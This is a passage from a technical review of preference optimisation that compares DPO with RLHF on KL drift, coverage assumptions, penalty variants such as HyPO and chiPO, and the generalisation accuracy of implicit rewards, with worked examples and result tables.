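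| Loss | Instruction following, 0.5B model | Instruction following, 7B model | School mathematics, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with NLL | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

DPO-Positive scored slightly below DPO on the larger model. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of about a point may be noise.

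Other remedies change how the loss pulls a response's probability back toward the reference. SquaredPO, the method in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, strengthens the regularisation on a chosen response as its probability falls. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 4.21% kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 99.63% under DPO. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) sets a target for each chosen response instead of for the margin. Its loss pushes the response's probability up until it is 1/α times the probability under the reference, where α is between 0 and 1, and pushes it back down beyond that point. At α = 0.1, the target is a log-ratio of 2.3 nats. The loss sets no corresponding lower limit for rejected responses.

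Preventing displacement does not guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that in its runs, a supervised term largely keeps the chosen responses from becoming less likely. It also cites Li's 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, none of which outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

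## Why the training responses decide how far the constraint reaches

Reverse KL is an average over responses sampled from the policy, whereas the DPO loss is an average over pairs that exist before training starts. A policy can therefore drift without changing the loss. Suppose a policy that starts equal to the reference moves 10% of its probability onto one strange response that has a probability of $10^{-40}$ under the reference, and multiplies the probability of every other response by 0.9. A response that rare is very unlikely to be in the training data. If it is absent, both log-ratios in every training pair fall by 0.105, so every margin is still zero and the loss is still log 2, but the reverse KL is now 8.9 nats. An explicit penalty would increase within a few dozen samples, since about one in ten would be the strange response, with a log-ratio of about 90 nats.

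Song and colleagues based their 2024 analysis of DPO on this difference. Estimating the reverse KL requires new samples from the policy, while estimating the forward KL needs only samples from the reference, which a fixed dataset can supply. In the example, the forward KL is 0.105 nats, and it would be the same if the strange response had a reference probability of $10^{-400}$.

### Global and local coverage

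Coverage describes how well the training responses represent those that a policy might produce. Song and colleagues assume that the responses in the pairs are samples from the reference model, so a policy has good coverage if no response is much likelier under the policy than under the reference. Global coverage requires this of every policy that training might return:

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\;\le\;C_{\text{glo}}\qquad\text{for all }\pi$$

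For a reference with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the constant is 10, because a policy can raise the third response's probability at most tenfold, from 0.1 to 1, and the others by less. For a language model the constant is far larger. If training could return a policy that nearly always gives one particular response, and this could be any response, then $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least roughly the number of possible responses, which was $10^{1500}$ in the earlier example.

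Local coverage requires the same inequality only of policies whose reverse KL from the reference is at most ε, with a constant $C_\varepsilon$ that depends on ε. This constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. It can still be enormous, because the reverse KL weights each log-ratio by how often the policy gives the response. For example, a policy with a reverse KL of 1 nat can assign probability 1% to a response that has probability of about $10^{-46}$ under the reference. Limiting the KL therefore does not guarantee local coverage, which is an extra assumption about the reference model.

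*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) defines a third version of the condition, for policies within a given forward KL of the reference. This version is far more demanding than the one for reverse KL, because even a small limit on the forward KL allows nearly unlimited probability ratios. For example, the policy with the strange response has a forward KL of 0.105 nats however rare the response is.

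### A good fit to the reward with unlimited drift

To show what can happen without global coverage, Song and colleagues used three responses and a reference model that never gives the third. They assumed that DPO learns the reward almost perfectly on the reference's own responses. In their construction the implicit reward, once the constant β log Z is added back, is too low by the same small amount δ for $y_1$ and $y_2$. With π* for the RLHF optimum, this means

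$$\pi(y_1)=\pi^*(y_1)\,e^{-\delta/\beta},\qquad \pi(y_2)=\pi^*(y_2)\,e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

The optimum gives all its probability to $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the policy gives the remaining $1-e^{-\delta/\beta}$ to $y_3$. At β = 0.1, $y_3$ gets 9.5% of the probability when δ = 0.01 and 63% when δ = 0.1. Because the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero, the reverse KL is infinite for any δ > 0.

More labels would not help, because the errors on $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal, so the margin between them is exactly right and the DPO loss is already at its minimum. An earlier counterexample by Shusheng Xu and co-workers relied on unanimous preference labels and large errors in the learned reward, but this one works even when the true rewards are bounded and the errors are small. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for IPO, whose finite target for the margin also applies only to responses in the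 data.

With global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee. Let $J$ be the RLHF objective with the true reward and ε the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference. Then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The constant appears because the policy may produce a response up to $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as often as the reference does, so an error on that response can count up to $C_{\text{glo}}$ times as much. A constant of 10 is tolerable, but a constant of $10^{1500}$ makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. Song and colleagues add that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes the implicit reward is accurate for every response. Supervised learning can ensure accuracy only on average, over responses like those in the training data.

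### The bound for RLHF

RLHF needs only local coverage, because its penalty limits the reverse KL directly. For a reward fixed in advance, recall that the optimum's reverse KL is at most its gain in average reward divided by β. If the learned reward always lies between −R′ and R′, the gain is at most 2R′, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Song and colleagues state this for the exact optimum, but the argument also covers a policy from an imperfect PPO run, provided it scores at least as high as the reference on the objective. For the exact optimum, they then prove a performance guarantee like the one for DPO, but with the local constant at ε = 2R′/β instead of the global one.

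The bound depends on R′. If the reward model could give $y_3$ an unlimited score, RLHF would fail on a similar example. Song and colleagues consider this unrealistic because RLHF code routinely clips or normalises rewards, and the clipping applies to whatever the policy generates. DPO's implicit reward, however, has no upper limit in general, and training code could clip it only for responses in the data.

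### Models that never give zero probability

A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero, so a reference that rules out $y_3$ completely is artificial. If response length is limited, the reverse KL is therefore finite, and is at most the negative logarithm of the reference's smallest response probability. But this limit is too high to be useful. If the reference gives each token of a 300-token response a probability of one in 100,000, the limit is at least about 3,450 nats.

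Song and colleagues give a second construction, in which every response can have a positive reference probability. The implicit reward is exact for every response except one, which has a reference probability of $1/n^4$ and is overrated by $n$. The mean squared error under the reference is therefore $n^2/n^4=1/n^2$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. If $n$ is 10, β is 0.1 and the true rewards are all zero, the error is 0.01, and the reference produces the overrated response once in 10,000 samples on average. Yet the policy produces it almost always, because its weight is $10^{-4}\times e^{100}$, while the weights of all the other responses sum to about 1. The forward KL is about 91 nats and the reverse KL about 9.2.

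Song and colleagues used this construction to show that the forward KL has no general upper bound. The reverse KL is also unbounded, but it grows slowly, approaching $4 \log n$. At $n=1{,}000$, when the overrated response has a reference probability of one in a trillion, the reverse KL is 28 nats. The softmax objection therefore rules out an infinite KL, but a good average fit on the reference's responses still does not keep the policy near the reference.

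The bound for RLHF is finite but loose. At R′ = 5 and β = 0.1 it allows 100 nats, which would make a response $10^{43}$ times as probable as under the reference. Many DPO runs stay well below 100 nats even though DPO has no such bound, so only experiments can show which method drifts further in practice.

### Adding an online penalty to DPO

The most direct test is to add the missing penalty. Song and colleagues proposed Hybrid Preference Optimization, or HyPO (unrelated to the HyPO of Yuan and colleagues, which changes the reference log-odds). At each step, the policy also generates responses to some training prompts, and the loss includes an estimate of the reverse KL on them:

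$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The new responses need no labels or reward model, because the penalty uses only their log-ratios. The penalty's gradient is correct for the reverse KL.

They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries and human preferences. Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters first learned from human-written summaries and then trained for one epoch on about 93,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.05 in both methods. GPT-4 judged 600 of the resulting summaries. The table gives averages over three runs:

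| Model | Method | Reverse KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 44.90 | 42.2% |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 27.07 | 46.4% |
| 2.8B | DPO | 68.95 | 44.4% |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 48.98 | 50.5% |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the DPO policies had moved from the reference model by at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token. HyPO reduced the reverse KL by many times the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for each method.

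The added penalty cut the drift by 29% and 40% even though its weight, λ = 0.0001, is surprisingly small. Near the reference, and with pairs from the current policy, the squared term in the DPO loss would contribute the gradient of the reverse KL with a weight of β²/2, which is 0.00125 here, more than ten times λ. One likely reason the small penalty still had an effect is that the DPO loss's own pull toward the reference weakens at large margins and applies to old responses.

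When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five epochs instead of one, HyPO also drifted less than DPO on 300 validation examples.

The experiment does not show that HyPO is better than DPO with a larger β, since both used a single value. Controlling the KL also does not account for everything RLHF does well, since Song and colleagues report that PPO still had a higher win rate. They suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better. The additional sampling also slows training. One epoch took one to two hours with DPO and four to five with HyPO.

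A second experiment compared DPO with HyPO for training the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations marked out of 10, fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but only to 8.09 with HyPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. In this experiment HyPO also had a penalty on response length, so the KL term may not explain all of the difference.

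*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes ComPO, a later method that uses online samples more cautiously. ComPO makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which of them raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, and uses the results to choose the direction of its update. The version with a theoretical guarantee computes the reverse KL of each proposed policy and rejects any policy that exceeds a limit. The practical version estimates the average log-ratio per token from the current policy's samples and takes smaller steps when the estimate is high.

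Smaller steps slow the drift but do not pull the policy back, so the practical version lacks the guarantee. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than without the online samples, by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B, 0.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.1 for Gemma-3-4B. These scores support using online samples, but they do not measure the distance from the reference.

### New pairs from the current policy

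Online DPO changes the data and can leave the loss unchanged. The policy repeatedly generates pairs of responses, an annotator or another model labels them, and training continues on the new pairs. Shangmin Guo and co-workers did this in 2024 with feedback from a language model. If the policy starts to produce a response that was missing from the original data, it soon turns up in a pair. In the three-response example, a policy that gives $y_3$ 9.5% of the time has an 86% chance of producing it at least once in ten pairs. Training on the labels can then lower its probability if it is worse than the alternatives. While margins are small, fresh pairs also restore the link between the DPO gradient and the gradient of the reverse KL.

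Online DPO does not necessarily keep the policy closer to the reference, however. If $y_3$ is the best response, labels will raise its probability further. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a variant called value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), whose online form even includes a push away from familiar responses. In each round, the current policy generates a pair, an annotator labels it, and the algorithm refits the policy to all the pairs so far by minimising

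$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is summed over the pairs and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ is a fixed comparison policy. If the comparison policy is the reference model, the second term is −αβ times the forward KL, so minimising it favours a larger distance from the reference. This encourages the policy to try responses whose reward is still uncertain. The offline form of VPO reverses the sign and pulls the policy towards the comparison policy, because no new labels will arrive to correct a mistake.

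When rewards are linear in known features, the online form's average shortfall on the RLHF objective is guaranteed to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The bound's constant contains $\exp(2r_{\max}+r_{\max}/\beta)$, where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the rewards. At $r_{\max}=1$ and β = 0.1 this is about 163,000, so the guarantee is too loose to be of much use for a run of realistic length. Chen and colleagues also describe a 2025 refinement by Li and Yan, which takes one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. It avoids the exponential factor, but the proof covers only separate actions with no shared features.

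HyPO penalises a new response that is unlikely under the reference, whether the response is good or bad, and needs no further labels. Online DPO uses new labels to determine whether the response is good, so its success depends on the annotator.

### When a KL penalty is too weak

A policy can exploit errors in the reward even under a correctly implemented reverse-KL penalty, because the penalty on a response grows only with the logarithm of its probability ratio. Suppose a reward model wrongly assigns a score of one million to a response that the reference produces with probability $10^{-20}$. A policy that produces this response 1% of the time and otherwise copies the reference has a reverse KL of 0.40 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, while the average reward rises by 10,000.

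Thomas Kwa and co-workers proved in 2024 that whenever the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not exponentially rare, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward at a small KL without being any more useful than the reference. The reward models that Kwa and co-workers measured were consistent with lighter tails, and clipping the reward prevents it from becoming arbitrarily high.

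Huang and colleagues show that KL can be too weak even when rewards lie in a narrow range. If rewards run from 0 to $R$, the optimum of the RLHF objective can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. They propose adding a χ² (chi-squared) penalty, which depends on the ratio itself. Under their combined penalty, the factor is at most about $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant. For $R=1$, the two expressions give these values:

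| β | KL penalty, exp(R/β) | KL and χ² penalty, 1 + R/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 21 |

The reason for choosing χ² lies in how reward errors carry over from the reference to the policy. If $e(y)$ is the error for a response, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,|e(y)|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e(y)^2\big]}$$

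The first factor is the square root of the average probability ratio, and that average equals one plus twice the χ²-divergence. The second is the error on responses like those in the data, which training can make small. Penalising the χ²-divergence therefore limits how much the error can grow when the policy moves away from the data. The reverse KL is the average log-ratio, which can be small even when the average ratio is very large.

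Their algorithm, χPO, uses this penalty in the same way as DPO uses KL. It replaces the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the ratio plus the log-ratio:

$$\log u\quad\longrightarrow\quad u+\log u,\qquad\text{where } u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards in a pair. The log-ratio has to stay because a χ² penalty alone can make the probability of a response exactly zero, which would break the derivation of the loss.

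### An example with four responses

To compare the penalties, Huang and colleagues use $n$ preference pairs for a prompt with four possible responses. The reference gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a poor response the rest of the time. The safe response has a reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner must infer which from the data. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any of the pairs. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one.

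For $n=10$ and β = 0.1, the formulas give these policies when that happens:

| | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response (reward 0.5) | 50% | 6.3% | 72% |
| Rare response, actually good (reward 1) | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Rare response, wrongly thought good (reward 0) | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Poor response (reward 0) | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
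| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 2.6 | 0.63 |

The DPO policy in this table is the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for the mistaken reward, so RLHF with the same reward model and a perfect explicit KL penalty would fail in the same way. The reverse KL is only 2.6 nats, well within the limit of 10 set by the range of rewards.

The comparison at equal β overstates χPO's advantage, because χPO's penalty is stronger at the same β. With β near 0.55, DPO reaches an average reward of 0.34 in this example, compared with 0.37 for χPO at its best setting. For $n=1{,}000$, the best settings give about 0.47 for DPO and 0.50 for χPO. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to argue that no value of β fixes DPO in general, because a small β lets the policy exploit errors and a large β prevents it from improving enough. They also report that adding a supervised loss to DPO fails on the example.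 χPO has a stronger guarantee. Given enough data, it does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies poorly.

### Experiments with χPO

In early 2025, Huang and colleagues compared DPO and χPO on the TL;DR task with a Pythia model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three runs:

| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
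|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does clearly better when β is very small or training runs too long, although it also lost about eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. It stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β, but the same β means a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO. The results therefore show that χPO tolerates poorly chosen settings better, not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

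χPO still computes its loss only on the training pairs. The extra ratio does make unseen drift slightly less attractive. In the earlier example of two policies with equal DPO loss, 0.626 at β = 0.1, the policy near the reference has a χPO loss of 0.575 and the one that gives the unseen response 94% of the time has a loss of 0.623. But as the probabilities of both training responses approach zero, the ratios vanish and the χPO loss approaches the DPO loss. The theorem excludes such policies by assuming that the implicit rewards of any two responses, in the data or not, differ by a limited amount. Clipping can help with this assumption on the training pairs, but it has no effect on responses that the data do not contain.

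## How well the implicit reward scores responses outside the training data

DPO fits the implicit reward to a fixed set of preference pairs, but the formula scores every possible response. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model. The coverage theorems describe the worst case, while later experiments measured the implicit reward's accuracy in ordinary runs.

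The usual test takes a prompt and two responses that were not in the training data. A person, a stronger model or an answer key determines which response is better. The implicit reward is right if the better response has the higher log-ratio. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 50%. Only the order matters, so neither β nor the constant for each prompt affects the score.

If the reference is the starting model, this accuracy also describes how training changed the policy, because the margin between two responses is the change in their log-odds since training began. An accuracy of 65% then means that training moved the odds towards the better response in 65% of the test pairs and towards the worse one in the rest. It doesn't measure how far the odds moved, because halving every margin would leave the accuracy unchanged.

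### New prompts and new sources of responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same preference data. The explicit reward model was a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score. They trained on one of three datasets (UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF), then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. Averaged over the three training sets, their accuracies were:

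| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data. On other datasets, the implicit reward was about 3 points less accurate on average, and the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. But the explicit reward's accuracy also fell by about 10 points on other datasets, so most of the drop was common to both.

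Lin and colleagues also varied prompts and responses separately to find out which kind of change matters. In one test, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but used new responses from Llama-3-8B models and had GPT-4 judge them. In another, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. The first test is closer to what happens during drift, when the policy starts to write responses unlike those in its training data.

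There were exceptions. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning tests, while the explicit reward scored 56.3%. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored higher, at 69.4% to 63.8%.

A more recent comparison also favours explicit rewards. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular request, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation of it for teenagers. Among models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the Tülu 3 reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the Tülu 3 DPO model 55.4%. When choosing the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%. Zhou and Li used existing models, so other differences in their training may have contributed to the gap.

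### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. They trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and distinguished changes in wording from changes in subject. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase chat responses or translate them into French or Spanish.

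| Training data | Test data | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out chat | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out mathematics | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

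The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed, and after training on mathematics it was hardly better than guessing on mathematics from another source. It did better than the explicit reward when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. That advantage may not be general, since in the 2024 experiments Gemma-2B's explicit reward, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning tests, compared with 71.7% for the implicit reward. Results on held-out chat also differed between the two studies. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, while Lin and colleagues found little or none. They used different models, and Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward.

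A smaller experiment shows that the implicit reward can fail badly on new wording. The prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly. Training the model to agree had therefore moved the odds towards disagreement in about 98% of the paraphrased pairs.

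### How token-level cues mislead the log-ratio

The explicit reward is the inner product of a weight vector with the hidden embedding of the whole response. If training changes only the weight vector, one step on a pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\,h_w-h_l\rangle$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar embedding, so its reward rises too.

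The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose that there are four possible answers, each starting at 25%, and the data prefer "Yes" to "No". With frozen hidden embeddings, training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount, here 2, and leaves the others alone. For comparison, the last row gives the explicit reward for a one-dimensional embedding of 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Sure", −0.9 for "Nope" and −1 for "No", with a trained weight of 2:

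| | Yes (chosen) | Sure | Nope | No (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after DPO | 77.6% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.4% |
| Log-ratio (nats) | 1.13 | −0.87 | −0.87 | −2.87 |
| Explicit reward | 2 | 1.8 | −1.8 | −2 |

The explicit reward ranks "Sure" above "Nope", although neither was in the data. The log-ratio is the same for both, and the policy now produces "Sure" less than half as often as before. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, with one-token responses and frozen embeddings, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training, while the explicit reward can generalise if similar answers have similar embeddings.

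In longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. Let $a$ be a token in the new response and $b$ a token in the chosen one, and let $q$ and $p$ be the policy's next-token distributions at those two positions. A training step changes the new response's log-ratio by a sum over all such pairs of positions. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings times a coefficient

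$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[a=b]-p(a)-q(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Suppose the model assigns 45% to "agree", 45% to "concur" and 10% to a third word at both positions. If both responses use "agree", the coefficient is 0.515. If the chosen response uses "agree" and the new one uses "concur", the coefficient is −0.485. When the embeddings are similar, raising the chosen response's probability therefore lowers the probability of its paraphrase. The terms for the rejected response have the opposite sign, so its paraphrases can gain probability.

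The theory assumes frozen embeddings, but Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments and still found the predicted weakness on paraphrases. They expect other factors to matter too, because sensitivity to wording does not explain why the implicit reward sometimes did better on a new subject.

### Other explanations

An implicit reward can rank answers correctly even if the policy almost never generates a correct one. Razin and colleagues proved that it can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so if the reference model finds a correct answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, the policy will still almost never find one. This weakens one possible explanation for the gap in accuracy, that an implicit reward is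 harder to learn because giving correct answers high scores also makes them more likely. Swamy and colleagues made a similar argument when they suggested that RLHF outperforms DPO because judging a summary is easier than writing one.

One experiment tested whether the implicit reward can recognize valid responses that the policy fails to generate. The task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, Pythia-1B's implicit reward distinguished valid from invalid routes with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though the policy generated no valid routes. Difficulty in writing good responses may still explain why DPO policies do worse than RLHF policies, but it doesn't explain the gap in ranking accuracy between implicit and explicit rewards.

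The gap also remained when Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward on the embeddings of every token in the response instead of only the last, and when they separately removed the reference model from the implicit reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) likewise found that removing the reference model did not reduce accuracy in mathematics. In these experiments, the reference model did not cause the implicit reward's errors and did little to prevent them.

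### Using the log-ratio to train models

Despite these weaknesses, the implicit reward can be accurate enough to improve a model. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) started from models already trained with DPO. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses, used the log-ratio to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again on the new pairs. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 12.7% to 20.7% for a Zephyr model and from 18.2% to 27.6% for a Llama 3 model.

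On 500 pairs of the Zephyr model's own responses, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, while an explicit reward trained on the same preference data agreed 62.4% of the time. The test probably favoured the implicit reward, because the pairs had been selected for having the largest differences in its scores, after an adjustment for length. This may be why the result seems to contradict the other comparisons. When Lin and colleagues ran a similar procedure on Gemma-2B, two rounds raised the win rate from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

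The bootstrapping also needed a length penalty. Without it, the responses with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen and colleagues got the best results by mixing the new pairs equally with the original preference data, and saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. Each round replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the log-ratio no longer measured distance from the original model.

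PRIME, the method in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), keeps the reward and the policy in separate networks. The policy writes solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and a program checks the answers. A second language model learns from these results to give correct solutions a high log-ratio. PRIME uses this model's log-ratio for each token as a process reward (a reward for intermediate steps), alongside the reward for the final answer. After 240 training steps, the policy averaged 41.0% on seven benchmarks, versus 36.9% when trained on the final-answer reward alone.

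Cui and colleagues had to keep updating the reward model, because when they froze it, its accuracy fell as the policy changed. Its accuracy rose when they trained it on the policy's latest solutions. They set the coefficient of the KL penalty to zero in every run, so the log-ratio was useful as a reward without any penalty on distance from the starting model. Using a recent copy of the policy as the reference, instead of the starting model, gave similar results.

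A model with a good implicit reward isn't necessarily a good policy, either. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trained several implicit reward models to choose the best of many solutions to a math problem. Only one of them improved as a policy, and it was the worst at choosing.

### Scores for individual steps

Token-level scores are less reliable than scores for whole responses because the training labels constrain only the sum of the token scores. If a three-token response has a log-ratio of 2, its tokens could contribute 2, 0 and 0, or 5, −4 and 1. Labels for every possible continuation would determine each token's contribution, since the probabilities at each step must add up to one, but real data cover very few continuations.

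Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* by training the average log-ratio of every partial solution to predict whether the final answer would be correct. They tested Qwen3-0.6B on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in mathematical reasoning. The F1 score, out of 100, was 27.8 for a DPO reward, 25.4 for an implicit reward trained only on complete solutions, and 39.1 for the new method. All three use log-ratios, so the problem must lie largely in how the reward was trained. But this experiment tested how well the rewards score partial solutions, not whether the new method is less sensitive to wording.

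Tool use adds a further problem because the outcome of an agent's action can be partly random. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the intermediate values then no longer cancel in the sum of the log-ratios, so even the optimal policy's log-ratios do not give the exact reward. For example, if a web search returns a useful page half the time, the agent's log-ratio for making the search is the same whether or not it returns one.

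### Reward errors as probability shifts

Suppose β is 0.1 and a reward overrates one unseen response by 1 relative to the alternatives. With an explicit reward model, this error doesn't change the policy until reinforcement learning begins, and even then the policy may never sample the response. If it does, training can raise the log-ratio to 10 nats too high before the KL penalty offsets the error. With an implicit reward, the log-ratio is already 10 nats too high, so the response is about 22,000 times too likely relative to the alternatives.

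An error in the reward distorts the optimal policy equally in RLHF and DPO, but in RLHF developers can test the reward model before training the policy, clip its scores, or rerun training with the same rewards and a larger β. After DPO, multiplying the log-ratio by a larger β changes the implicit reward but not the policy. DPO also has no separate penalty to offset the error, since every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward.

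Many such errors have no visible effect, because a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ remains practically impossible even after becoming 22,000 times likelier. Errors that affect many responses in the same way are more serious. One example is the bias towards length. If long responses have higher log-ratios than short ones, training has shifted the policy towards long responses.

As in online DPO, new samples can correct errors that a fixed dataset misses. *VIMPO* (2026) uses the policy's log-ratio, as DPO does, but trains it to match the rewards of responses the policy has just generated. Standard DPO has no such feedback, and a high score on held-out pairs does not make up for its absence. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed test distribution can show whether a bias has been removed from a reward or shifted to another feature, even when the true rewards are known.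 In their RLHF experiment, a length penalty made responses shorter as intended but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Evaluating the trained policy's responses can detect such a change, whether the reward is explicit or implicit.

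## What β controls, and how far DPO models move

In most descriptions of DPO, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, instead treats β as "alignment pressure" that moves the policy more when it is larger. Both descriptions have some basis in the DPO loss. A larger β lowers the margin at which training settles when labels disagree, but it also multiplies the gradient, so the policy moves faster early in training.

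### The final margin and the first step

In the derivation of DPO, β is the weight on the KL penalty. Pollanen writes that common derivations relate β inversely to how strongly the model is tied to the reference, which is backwards. With noisy labels, the margin that gives the lowest loss is proportional to 1/β, so doubling β halves it.

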